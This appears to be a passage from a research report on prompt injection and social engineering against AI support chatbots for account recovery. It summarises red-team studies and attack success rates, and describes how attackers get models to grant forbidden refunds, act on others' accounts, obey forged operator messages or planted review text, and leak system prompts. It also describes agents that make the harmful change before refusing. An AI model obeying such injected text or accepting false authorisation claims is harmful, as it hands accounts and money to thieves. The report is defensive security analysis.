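- The account service makes the change only if it finds a record that the requester has proved ownership of that account.
- Only the verification system can write such a record.
- Therefore no conversation can change the address of an account unless the requester has proved ownership of it.

A thief could copy Ruth's sentence but give his own address. Without the check, the account service carries out any command from the support system, so Ruth is safe only if the model would refuse in every conversation the thief might try. Testers can sample only some of those conversations.

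With the check in place, the same conversation can produce the same command, but the account service finds no proof of ownership and refuses it. Testers have a short list of cases to try: the proof is missing, has expired, belongs to another account, or has already been used for an earlier change. The length and cleverness of the chat make no difference. The refusals are also useful because, as David C notes, an attacker usually has to refine an attack, and failed tool calls can reveal it early.

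Comparing addresses, as Meta described, is a simpler check, but it works only for password resets. If the service used it for changes of address, it would refuse everyone, because a new address is never already on file.

Amer and colleagues argue formally that no algorithm can tell from the text of an arbitrary program whether it will ever take a harmful action. A monitor that watches the program run, however, can stop every harmful action without blocking anything else. The monitor needs a list of the actions that count as harmful, and it must see every action and be able to stop each one. "An address change with no earlier proof of ownership" can go on that list, because code can check the record of earlier events for that proof.

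Whether a monitor checks everything depends on the engineering, and Instagram got it wrong. By Meta's account, a request took a code path that did not compare addresses properly. ServiceNow's agent violated a different premise by accepting confirmation from the same conversation that the impostor controlled. The proof was sound in both cases, but it gives no assurance to a platform that hasn't verified the premises. The goal, as OpenAI puts it in its guidance for companies, is for authorization controls to stay effective even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

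In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proves a more elaborate positive result about agents that fix a plan from the user's request before they read anything untrusted. If a monitor removes every tool that planted instructions could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores those tools, the instructions cannot leak anything that the plan itself would not have leaked. The theorem assumes, among other things, that each successful injection triggers a single call. Dongol checked his proofs in Isabelle/HOL, another proof-verifying program.

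The theorem does not apply well to account recovery. The untrusted text is the user's opening message, so the monitor would have to remove the account tools before the chat began. The theorem also assumes that the person making the request is trustworthy, but that person may be trying to steal the account. It excludes agents whose model chooses every tool call. It covers data leaks, but not actions that leak no data, such as locking someone out of their account.

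Some of Dongol's small examples are still useful. In one, a user approves a reply, and an attacker uses a planted instruction to send private data under that approval. Requiring the user to approve the exact content prevents this. By the same logic, a proof of ownership should name the new address as well as the account. Otherwise, an attacker could plant text in the conversation and use Ruth's genuine proof to attach someone else's mailbox. Dongol also notes that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure by his definition, so someone has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

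### The Rule of Two in a recovery chatbot

Meta's Agents Rule of Two turns these ideas into a design rule. If a chatbot takes untrustworthy input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate externally, its designers have to remove one of these properties or supervise the chatbot. The rule applies to a chatbot that recovers accounts for strangers, because it has all three properties.

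A recovery chatbot can't exclude untrustworthy input, because it must take requests from people whom the platform cannot yet identify. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that avoids such input by reading messages only from trusted senders.

Removing a chatbot's power to change accounts only partly solves the problem. A chatbot that could read a user's account but not alter it would still communicate externally, because it would send its replies to whoever was typing. If that person were a thief, they might learn the user's phone number.

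The remaining option is to remove the chatbot's access to sensitive systems. It could still explain the procedure, work out which kind of recovery someone needs and send them to a verification page. This is little more than a conversational help page, though it may help a confused person who has just lost an account.

Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session if the switch breaks the attacker's path. For account recovery, the stranger would first talk to a chatbot with no access. The verification system would then check ownership outside the chat, and a new session would open with access only to the account the user had proved they owned. A user who manipulated the model at that point could misuse only their own account.

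In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule, partly because it covers harmful changes as well as stolen data. He soon added the objection that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without private data. For example, a chatbot that could trigger password resets but see none of this data would let a prankster flood strangers with reset emails. Meta says that satisfying the rule is not enough, and mentions users who confirm a warning without thinking. The rule counts properties but doesn't specify how good the supervision must be, so a recovery chatbot's security depends mostly on what Meta calls "another reliable means of validation."

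### People who cannot pass the check

The best reply to the fixed-check argument is that account recovery exists for people who cannot pass the normal check. The platform can accept another form of proof, but some people will have lost that too. If it decides to help any of them, a person or a system has to judge whether their story is true.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) prove that no policy can avoid this limit. Suppose that Ruth's request and a thief's look identical in everything the platform can observe, including the results of any verification. Any policy must then approve both with the same probability *p*, so the thief succeeds with probability *p* and Ruth is turned away with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

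The proof applies equally to a language model, a clerk, a judge or a line of code. A more intelligent model would do no better, because there is no difference between the two requests for it to notice. But the theorem holds only where such a pair of requests exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't claim that every system has one, and they point out that additional verification can make the two requests distinguishable.

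Letting a thief take over an account and locking out an honest user need not be equally bad. Suppose that 99% of a group of indistinguishable requests are honest. Approving them all does more good than harm as long as one takeover is less than 99 times as bad as one lockout, a condition many platforms might accept. But the share of honest requests depends on the policy, because more thieves will tell a certain story once word spreads that it works. If thieves send half of the requests, approval is worthwhile only if a takeover is no worse than a lockout. A lenient rule whose first-month results look fine can therefore be disastrous by the third month.

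The reply shows that a fixed check reduces the number of people whose cases need judgment, but not to zero. This doesn't justify a design in which the model controls access, because letting the model decide adds risk without any benefit for everyone who can still produce a proof.

### Ways to break the tie, and what they cost

The same theorem implies that a remedy helps with this group only if it lets the platform observe something new. The common remedies do this, but they also place some burden on honest users.

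**Notice and a waiting period** are needed together because a warning to the old address helps only if the owner has time to object. If a thief's victim notices and objects with probability *q*, the thief's chance of success falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *q*), while Ruth's stays at *p*. A longer wait should raise *q*, but it also keeps Ruth locked out for longer, which is a serious loss if she runs a shop from the account and only a nuisance if she keeps holiday photos there.

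A worse problem is that the notice gives a veto to whoever controls the account's contact address now. If a thief has taken over the account and replaced the address, the thief receives the notice and objects when the real owner asks for recovery. Sending notices to earlier addresses helps, provided that the platform keeps those addresses on record and an old address doesn't carry a permanent veto. But Ruth's old mailbox belongs to her former employer, whose IT staff might read the notice and learn about an account that doesn't concern them.

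**Identity documents** provide evidence from outside the chat, but proving who someone is helps only if the platform knows who owns the account. A passport in Ruth's name proves little about an account called "sunflower22" that never had a real name attached. Users who chose a pseudonym for good reason would have to give it up, and some people have no valid document. The platform would also be collecting copies of passports, which are valuable to thieves. A forged or altered image can again make an attacker indistinguishable from the owner, as reportedly happened with selfies at Instagram.

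People overrate human review more often than any other remedy. A reviewer who sees the same transcript as the model faces the same tie, and the theorem applies to both. Review helps only if the reviewer can obtain new evidence, for example by calling a number that was on the account long before the request. Amer and colleagues warn that a token human approval step is not responsible oversight, and ask that reviewers have the information, time and authority to challenge an outcome. Such reviewers are expensive, so honest users will have to wait. Reviewers may also be less likely to believe users who write awkwardly or in a less common language. Dongol's point about exact approval applies here too. The reviewer should approve a specific address for a specific account, and ordinary code should block anything else.

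A language model can still contribute to the judgment that remains, if it can only make the checks stricter. Suppose that fixed rules set the minimum requirements for every recovery, and the model may add a delay or send a case to a reviewer but can never waive a requirement. A thief who completely fools the model must then still meet the same requirements he would have faced without it. The burden again falls on honest people, since the model will sometimes flag someone like Ruth for no good reason and make her wait longer.

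## Controlled experiments on customer-service agents

Researchers measure how often support chatbots give in to dishonest customers, a rate that none of these theorems gives. They invent a company, put a language model in charge of its customer service and attack the model many times. Their published attack success rates range from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted as an attempt and what it let the attacker do.

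### How such an experiment works

The simulated company is usually a database of invented customers and orders. The model receives a written policy, such as a limit on refunds, and tools for reading and changing the database. An attacker then tries to make the model do something the policy forbids. The attacker can be a person, another language model or a fixed script. A judge decides whether the attack succeeded.

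Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM (2025) built the experiment in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* from τ-bench, a public test of how well a model serves the customers of a simulated airline and a simulated shop. The customers in τ-bench are honest, so the researchers had to find or create requests that the policy forbids. For the airline, they ran a model with no policy on all 50 tasks, compared its actions with the correct ones and inspected the differences by hand. They found 20 tasks in which the customer wanted something against the rules, such as canceling a nonrefundable ticket. For the shop, they added a rule that the model must authenticate a customer before any sensitive action, and gave it a tool for doing so. This produced 30 more tasks, in which an attack succeeds if the model takes a sensitive action without authenticating the customer.

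In their experiment, an attack succeeds only if the model carries out the forbidden action the attacker wanted. A model that misunderstands the request and does nothing useful therefore counts as having resisted, so a low attack success rate can reflect incompetence as well as caution.

A judge who reads the conversation can reach a different verdict from one who inspects the database. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits often made the harmful change first and refused afterwards. A judge who scored only the final reply would have counted those cases as successful defenses.

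### Airline rules and identity checks

In the IBM experiment, the attacker was a group of language models. One searched the company's policy for weak points, another planned a false story, a third listed facts to leave out, and a fourth conducted the conversation. Each task ran four times, with up to 30 turns per conversation. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the levels are out of date, but the contrast between the two companies is still useful.

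In the airline experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o granted the attacker's forbidden requests in 70% of runs. A simulated customer who made the same requests with no plan succeeded in 42.5% of runs, so more than half of the attacker's successes may have come from the model's ordinary mistakes in applying a complicated policy. A well-known generic text for overriding a model's rules succeeded in 35% of runs, less often than simply asking.

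At the shop, GPT-4o skipped authentication in 3 of 120 runs (2.5%). Qwen2.5, the weakest of the five models, skipped it in 31.7%. One likely reason for the gap between the companies is that the airline's rules often depended on facts the attacker could simply assert, such as a medical reason for canceling, while the shop's rule depended on whether a tool had run.

The shop is the closer comparison for account recovery, so its 2.5% success rate (three of 120 runs) is mildly encouraging. That rate is still far too high for a platform with millions of accounts, and with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 7%. A fixed check would have enforced the shop's rule with any of the five models.

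Nakash and colleagues instead tried three defenses that only changed the text the model received. They told the model that the policy took priority over the customer, repeated the whole policy before every reply, or repeated only the relevant rules. Repeating only the relevant rules worked best, but with four tries per task, the attacker still succeeded on more than 80% of tasks on average across the models.

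The attacker had the unusual advantage of being able to read the company's policy. When the researchers removed the attacker's policy-analysis component, its success rate at the airline fell from 70% to 55%. The attacker was also limited because it did not learn from previous attempts. In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that revises its attacks after failures. They found 44 successful attacks across four web applications, though these targeted agents that browse the web for a user.

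### Profit-seeking customers

Zhang's benchmark from December 2025 covers more kinds of business in less depth. It consists of 100 scripted messages from customers seeking undeserved benefits, across ten settings such as an airline, a hotel and a bank. Five models answered each message once. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 then scored each answer from 0 to 5 for how far it went along with the demand, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success for the customer.

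Attack success depended more on the setting than on the model. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time at the airline and 28% at the hotel, but only 13% to 17% of the time at the bank, the car dealer and the shopping hotline, and 2% to 6% at the health care portal and the second-hand marketplace. Each setting had about ten messages, so a few badly written policies or unusually good scripts could explain part of these differences. But the airline also did badly in the IBM experiment, which again suggests that rules with many exceptions are easier for a dishonest customer to exploit.

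After adjustment for the setting and the judge, the success rate was 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, 8.5% for GPT-4o, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22.5% for GPT-5 and 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. Both judges were also among the models tested. They ranked the attack techniques in the same order, which is reassuring, but two language models can make the same errors, and Zhang recommends checking the scores against a human-reviewed sample.

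The models in this benchmark had no tools and could not pay anyone. A success means the model's first reply agreed to something improper. In a live system, the true success rate could be lower because ordinary software might block the payment, or higher because a customer could keep arguing after a refusal.

### Refund fraud in a simulated support desk

Chen and colleagues tested models on a platform that simulates more than 50 online services. In the customer-service part, a model can issue refunds and store credit, change orders and send emails. The policy caps store credit at $100 per incident and requires a human manager for refunds above $750 per item or $1,500 per order. After each attack, a program checks the simulated services for the forbidden change.

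An automated attacker refined each attack for up to ten rounds against GPT-5.1. The researchers kept the attacks that worked and replayed them, unchanged, against other models. The resulting success rates measure how well attacks that worked on GPT-5.1 transfer to other models. They are higher than the success rate of a typical first try because the researchers dropped the attacks that failed against GPT-5.1. They are probably lower than what an attacker could reach by tuning the attacks to each model, which makes the models that differ most from GPT-5.1 look better in the comparison.

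In the direct attacks, the attacker is the customer, as in a thief's conversation with a support chatbot. When the attacker stated the goal openly, the models refused nearly everything. Refund fraud was the exception, with success rates of 25% for GPT-5.4 and 10% in three other set-ups. The refined attacks did much better:

| Model and surrounding software | Refund and credit fraud | Acting on another customer's account | All six attack categories | Honest tasks completed |
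|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 95% | 95% | 70% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 95% | 84% | 65% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 95% | 74% | 61% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 75% | 32% | 40% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI Agents SDK | 45% | 0% | 31% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 50% | 26% | 28% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 25% | 32% | 18% | 91% |
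| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 0% | 0% | 1% | 91% |

Judging by the percentages, the experiment included only 20 fraud attacks. Opus 4.6 was clearly much harder to defraud than GPT-5.2, but zero successes in 20 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, so it was not necessarily immune.

Refund fraud is hard to recognize because honest and fraudulent refunds use the same tool call. To tell them apart, the model has to compare the request with the policy's limits and the customer's history. A request to cancel fifty strangers' purchases looks wrong whatever the records contain, and such attacks rarely worked when they came from the customer.

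Acting on another customer's account is the category closest to account takeover. The attacker logs in as one customer and gets the model to change something that belongs to another. In one set-up, this worked in 95% of attacks on GPT-5.2. A fixed check that limits every tool call to the logged-in customer's own records would stop these attacks, whichever model the company uses.

The table also shows that attack success depends heavily on the software that passes messages and tool calls between the model and the simulated company. About 1% of attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded under one program and 18% under another. A platform therefore can't determine its own risk from a published figure for the model it has licensed. The most resistant set-up also completed 91% of ordinary tasks, so resisting attacks did not require refusing honest customers. GPT-OSS-120B did fairly well against attacks, but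 this was because it often tried to help the attacker and failed.

Averaged over all set-ups, attacks through the chat alone succeeded 30.6% of the time. When the attacker could also plant supporting text in the company's records, the rate was 62.5%. Adding doctored descriptions of the model's tools did not raise the rate further (61.4%). The model is evidently more likely to act on a false story if it looks up the order and finds a note that supports the story. The comparison is imperfect, because the attacks in each group may have had different goals, but the gap is large.

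Whether a real attacker could plant such text depends on the platform. Customers can often add a note to an order, but they can't normally write in a staff log or edit tool descriptions. The 30.6% figure is therefore more relevant to a thief who has only a chat window, while the higher figure should concern platforms whose chatbots treat customer-written fields as if staff had written them.

In one indirect attack, an attacker planted forged manager approvals in an order's records before an honest customer asked for a small credit for a late delivery. Opus 4.6 refused, but Gemini 3 Pro granted $325. Gemini could look up the guideline that set a $100 cap, but it treated the forged approval as overriding the cap.

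### A public competition

Scripts and automated attackers can miss tricks that people would think of. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers as sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which succeeded.

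That is about 3.4% of attempts. The paper also gives an overall rate of 12.7%, which is successes divided by user sessions, each of which could include several attempts. Anyone comparing experiments has to check which denominator each one uses, since the same data can make a model look almost four times as vulnerable.

Direct attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while indirect attacks, hidden in material the model read, succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as unauthorized transactions, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. A thief who talks to a support chatbot is making a direct attack, so the lower figures are the relevant ones unless the chatbot also reads documents or notes that outsiders can edit.

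Every model eventually committed every type of violation the organizers targeted. In one simulated job, the model worked as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records and had instructions never to look up anyone but the current user. But the lookup tool accepted any patient's number, so a user could trick the clerk into misusing its access, a weakness known as the "confused deputy" problem. The organizers left this weakness in deliberately because they wanted to test the models, but a company that copied the design would be relying on the model alone to protect patients' records.

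The researchers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. Depending on the model, the models broke 20% to 60% of the rules after one try at each, and most broke nearly all of them within 10 to 100 tries. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a model that anyone can rent, then use that attack on a platform's chatbot without leaving failed attempts in the platform's logs.

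### Have newer models improved?

In 2025, there was only weak evidence that models were becoming more resistant to attacks. The competition results showed only a limited link between a model's general ability and its resistance. In Zhang's benchmark, attacks succeeded against the newer GPT-5 more than twice as often as against GPT-4o.

Since then, Anthropic's models have become much better at resisting indirect prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan test in late 2025, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single try and 63% of the time within 100 tries. Attacks on rival models succeeded up to 92% of the time. By summer 2026, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based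 prompt injection*.

The figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 probably come from different benchmarks. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that a new benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, replaced the old one because Claude models had nearly stopped failing it. The drop from 5.5% to 2.0% is a fair comparison because both figures come from the new benchmark.

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 scenarios where it controlled a web browser. If those scenarios are typical, the true rate of successful attacks is probably below about 2.3%. The result applies to Anthropic's own browser software. A platform that builds a support chatbot on the same model may not have the same protections.

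On September 1, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different restrictions. In it, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the external test of indirect injection. In June, Anthropic had reported that the previous version, Mythos 5, achieved the best result up to then on a Gray Swan benchmark.

However, indirect injection is a different problem from a lying customer. According to the September document, Mythos 5.1 accepts "unverifiable claims of authorization" somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A thief who says he owns an account is making such a claim. A model can get better at ignoring instructions hidden in a web page and still become slightly more likely to accept a user's false claims, and the second change matters more for account recovery.

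In DTap's customer-service tests, which include lying customers, OpenAI's models improved modestly. The average success rate of direct attacks fell from 70% for GPT-5.2 to 65% for GPT-5.4 in one set-up, and from 61% for GPT-5.2 to 50% for GPT-5.5 in another. The rate fell much more steeply between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, from 28% to 1%, but Opus is a larger and more expensive line of models than Sonnet, so not all of that drop is progress over time.

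Developers are difficult to compare because they publish different things. By early 2026, Anthropic had released attack success rates for up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI and Google had not, according to VentureBeat. Outsiders are providing some of the missing data. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, report a second large public competition, but it also concerns indirect injection. Resistance to hidden instructions has clearly improved, at least at Anthropic, but the evidence on dishonest customers is thinner and less consistent.

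### What repetition does to a low rate

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts and about an 87% chance in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

The 2.0% rate for Opus 5 already allows for 15 attempts, so it can't be used in this formula. The rate for a single attempt was 0.2%, according to TechFeed. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed is about 18%.

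Independence means that the result of one attempt tells you nothing about the next. Several of the experiments measured both single and repeated attempts, so it is possible to check how well the formula does:

| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, airline rules | 70% | 4 | 99% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, shop's authentication rule | 2.5% | 4 | 10% | 7% |
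| Qwen2.5, shop's authentication rule | 31.7% | 4 | 78% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injections | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injections | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2% |

The formula overestimates the chance of eventual success every time, probably because some targets are easy and others very hard. Suppose that one attack scenario in ten works 20% of the time and the other nine never work. The average success rate is still 2%, but 100 attempts at each will succeed in almost exactly 10% of scenarios, far below the 87% the formula predicts. More generally, each extra percentage point of success on a single attempt adds less to the chance of eventual success than the one before, so averaging over unequal targets gives a lower result than putting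 their average rate into the formula.

The formula can underestimate the risk when attackers learn from a failed attempt and improve the next one. VentureBeat cites a test by the company Promptfoo in which attempts to make GPT-5.2 produce forbidden content succeeded 4.3% of the time at first, but 78.5% of the time when the attacker could continue over several turns. The IBM researchers also saw models accept a false claim later in the conversation after first rejecting it, although a firm refusal usually ended the attack.

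If a platform locks account recovery after three failures, an attacker who succeeds on 2% of attempts has a 5.9% chance of taking over any one account. The lock doesn't limit attempts across accounts, so someone willing to take any account could try up to three times on each of 1,000 accounts and expect to take over about 59. To prevent this, the platform also has to detect that the attempts are related, for example because they use the same wording or device.

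### What carries over to real platforms

The experiments probably exaggerate the danger in several ways. Their simulated tools mostly carry out the model's requests, while a real account service may reject them. The experiments also have no fraud detection, such as the risk scores that Google and LinkedIn use, no limits on how fast or how often the attacker can try, and no warning that reaches the account owner in time to object. A platform with all of these protections should do much better than the model does in the laboratory. Instagram had some of them, but its recovery tool still carried out the requests it should have rejected.

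Other differences make the experiments understate the risk. An automated attacker has nothing to gain and stops when its budget runs out. Even the people in the public competition earned an average of less than $3 in prize money per successful attempt. The group that boasted of seizing Instagram names worth more than half a million dollars had much more reason to persist. Account thieves can also see whether the reset link arrives, so they can improve their attacks roughly as the competition's participants did.

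These experiments also only loosely resemble account recovery. The IBM shop experiment tested whether a model skips authentication, and DTap tested whether one logged-in customer can reach another's account. Neither tested a locked-out stranger who has lost every normal proof of ownership and asks the chatbot to believe him. A platform would have to write that test itself, using its own recovery policy and including honest users like Ruth among the simulated customers.

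The absolute rates are therefore poor forecasts for any particular platform. They also can't predict the number of takeovers, because a laboratory experiment can't measure how many thieves will try. Comparisons within one experiment are more useful, since the systems being compared face the same attacks and lack the same protections. An operator choosing between two models, or between two programs for running the same model, has good reason to test both against the same attacks first. In DTap, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 1% of the time when it ran in one program and 18% in another.

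## Measurements of live chatbots and of attacks on them

The number of accounts that thieves take over through support chatbots depends on how many live chatbots have a weakness that outsiders can reach and how many outsiders try to exploit one. Laboratory tests can't measure either number. Researchers have measured the first reasonably well for small websites, but not for large platforms. Several organizations have published counts relevant to the second, but most count attacks on something other than support chatbots.

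### Chatbots on ten thousand websites

A shop or town council can add a chatbot to its website by installing a plugin, a ready-made add-on that connects the site to a language model from a company such as OpenAI. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues examined 17 of these plugins in *When AI Meets the Web* (2025). Seven were for WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, and ten worked on any site.

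To find the WordPress plugins, the researchers went through 116 search results in the WordPress marketplace and discarded plugins with fewer than 50 installations, plugins that only generated articles, and plugins they could not run or customize. They found the other ten through search engines and comparison articles. Each plugin leaves a recognizable trace in the code of pages that use it, so the team searched for these traces in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. They found 10,417 websites with these traces in the August 2024 archive and 17,474 in the April 2025 archive.

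That is growth of 68% in eight months, but two plugins with no August figure account for almost 1,200 of the April sites. Without them, the growth is 56%. When the team visited 200 of the sites in September 2024, only 125 had a chatbot that answered. If that share held for the whole list, about 6,500 of the 10,417 sites had a working chatbot. Where the chatbot did not answer, the owner had often run out of credit with OpenAI.

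The study left out more expensive products such as Zendesk and Intercom, which the researchers considered less prone to these weaknesses. It also provides little evidence about platforms such as Facebook and Airbnb, which have far more engineers than a typical plugin customer. Only 7.5% of the sites ranked among the million most popular, though the list included local governments, universities and international airports. No newer study seems to have replaced it yet. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, a November 2026 paper about chatbots that manipulate customers, still relied on the earlier study's figure of 10,000 websites.

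### Forged conversations and customer reviews

A language model keeps no record of a chat between messages, so other software has to supply the earlier messages each time. Eight of the plugins left this to the visitor's browser and did not check the history it sent back. A visitor with some technical skill could add replies the chatbot had never given and, in seven of the eight, instructions that appeared to come from the operator. The site owner's dashboard showed no sign of the forgery. About 8,000 of the sites, or roughly three-quarters, used one of these eight plugins.

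The team tested 300 randomly chosen live sites that used the most popular plugin, trying to make each chatbot reveal its operator's instructions, which models usually learn to keep confidential. Asking directly worked on 1% of the sites, a forged operator message on 56%, and a forged chatbot reply on 55%. At least one attempt succeeded on 219 sites (73%). Attack success rates are rarely measured on live customer-facing chatbots, but the harm here was small, since about three-quarters of the instructions were minor variations on standard templates. A chatbot that reveals its instructions would also not necessarily carry out a sensitive request, such as changing a stranger's email address.

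The weakness was a missing check in ordinary software, as at Instagram, and ordinary software techniques can fix it. A plugin can keep the history on its own server, or attach a digital signature to each genuine message so the server can recognize forgeries. Kaya and colleagues warned the eight developers in October 2024. By December, the developer of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its server. The developer of the second most popular plugin replied that some customers needed to modify messages. It left the weakness in place but began logging a warning when it detected a forgery.

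In the April 2025 counts, the eight plugins ran on about 13,300 sites, of which 7,600 used the repaired one. If none of the other seven had changed, the repair reduced the number of vulnerable sites to about 5,700, from three-quarters of the total to a third.

The second weakness was in the fifteen plugins that could copy text from the owner's website so that the chatbot could answer questions about it. These plugins did not separate the owner's text from what customers had written, so an attacker could plant instructions in a product review, a form of indirect prompt injection. Seven plugins made this worse by passing the copied text to the model with the same authority as the operator's instructions.

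To find out how often this happened on live sites without planting anything, the researchers asked the chatbots of 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin about customers' complaints. Of these shops, 36 displayed customer reviews, and 13 of those 36 had chatbots that repeated details from the reviews. That is 13% of the full sample, but with only 100 shops, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 21%. It is probably above 13%, because each chatbot received at most five questions and some refused to discuss customers at all.

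### Few of them could act on an account

An account thief also needs a chatbot that can take actions useful to him. The most popular plugin introduced tools in February 2025 and accidentally revealed which tools each site had enabled. By April, 144 chatbots had at least one tool. The plugin ran on about 7,600 sites, so the share was just under 2%. Most of these tools searched the web or offered appointment links. Another 42 chatbots had tools that the site's owner had built, and leaked descriptions suggest these included order lookups, database access and password recovery.

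At most a few dozen of these chatbots could therefore access an account in the spring of 2025. The share is probably much higher now, since the 144 chatbots had gained their tools within about three months of the feature's launch. Still, the headline figure of 10,000 websites is a poor estimate of how many could have given an attacker access to an account, because it counts every site with a trace of one of the plugins, whether or not its chatbot worked or was open to forgery.

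The researchers built a copy of the kind of chatbot they had observed instead of attacking tools on live sites, which might have changed real data. They made the copy a sales agent for a water-bottle company and tested attacks on it with 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one attack, the visitor tried to make the chatbot post a malicious link in a channel that all the company's staff could read. The table gives average success rates over ten runs per model.

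| Attacker's goal | Operator's instructions | Ordinary message | Forged chatbot reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the instructions | Lax | 28% | 41% |
| Reveal the instructions | Strict | 0% | 38% |
| Reveal the instructions | Strict, coding banned | 1% | 42% |
| Get unrelated coding done | Lax | 10% | 59% |
| Get unrelated coding done | Strict | 0% | 38% |
| Get unrelated coding done | Strict, coding banned | 0% | 15% |
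| Misuse a tool | Lax | 37% | 48% |
| Misuse a tool | Strict | 38% | 67% |
| Misuse a tool | Strict, coding banned | 37% | 71% |

Strict instructions stopped ordinary visitors from getting free coding help but did not protect the tool, which matters most for account security. The averages also hide large differences between developers. An ordinary message made Google's models misuse the tool every time, Anthropic's in 33% to 40% of runs and OpenAI's in at most 2%. Stricter instructions for the tool cut the success of these attacks by 40% to 75%. A fixed check that accepted only the channel and topics the operator had chosen would have stopped this particular attack on all 11 models.

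In another test, the attacker planted an instruction in a product review to make the chatbot promote a rival's bottles to an honest customer. Attacks worked least often when the plugin labeled the copied text as the output of a tool, but even with strict instructions they succeeded about 5% to 10% of the time. When the plugin added the text to the operator's instructions, some of the more advanced models followed the planted instruction every time, perhaps because they are better at following instructions in general.

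These models date from 2024 and 2025, and some newer ones resist planted instructions much better, so the rates are out of date. The plugin weaknesses may last longer, because a site owner who switches to a newer model keeps the old plugin.

### Decoys and free computing

One way to count attacks is to set up a honeypot, a decoy that looks like a working system but has no real users. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to contact it, so most of the traffic it receives is at least suspicious.

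For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) of the Technical University of Denmark ran four decoys from June 29 to September 20, 2026. The decoys imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the interactions were requests for the server's list of models or its version. The most common prompts were arithmetic questions such as 7 times 8, presumably to check that a model was answering. A small minority were serious attacks, including attempts to steal credentials or to make the server mine cryptocurrency.

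The total depends heavily on the decoys used. A simple decoy on a commercial cloud service recorded 156,169 interactions, while a more realistic one on the university's network recorded 20,465. The total also depends on individual senders, since a single address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of all those recorded.

Two other projects also counted attacks, but in different units. Elzer and colleagues cite HIVE-AI, which imitated five kinds of AI service and collected 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. In *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, GreyNoise, which sells information about such attacks, reports 91,403 attack sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. A session can contain many requests, and the projects had different numbers of decoys in different places, so their figures can't be combined to show a trend over time.

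None of the three projects imitated a support chatbot. People who search the internet for unprotected model servers mostly want free computing power or login details for other systems. Someone who wants a short Instagram username has no reason to contact an Ollama server. A decoy shop with fake customer accounts and a chatbot that appeared able to reset the account passwords would provide more evidence about attacks on support chatbots.

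Some people misuse support chatbots to get free computing. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention a project that turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's support chatbot into a programming assistant. They found 513 open-source projects that repackage free AI services for other uses, mostly against the providers' terms, and 93% of them began in 2026. Most of the projects draw on general assistants such as DeepSeek and Gemini, so the figure shows growing interest in free AI more than in support chatbots. Projects from earlier years that have since been deleted would also be missing from the count, which could inflate the 2026 share. This misuse costs the operator money but does not affect customers' accounts.

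### Planted instructions on the web

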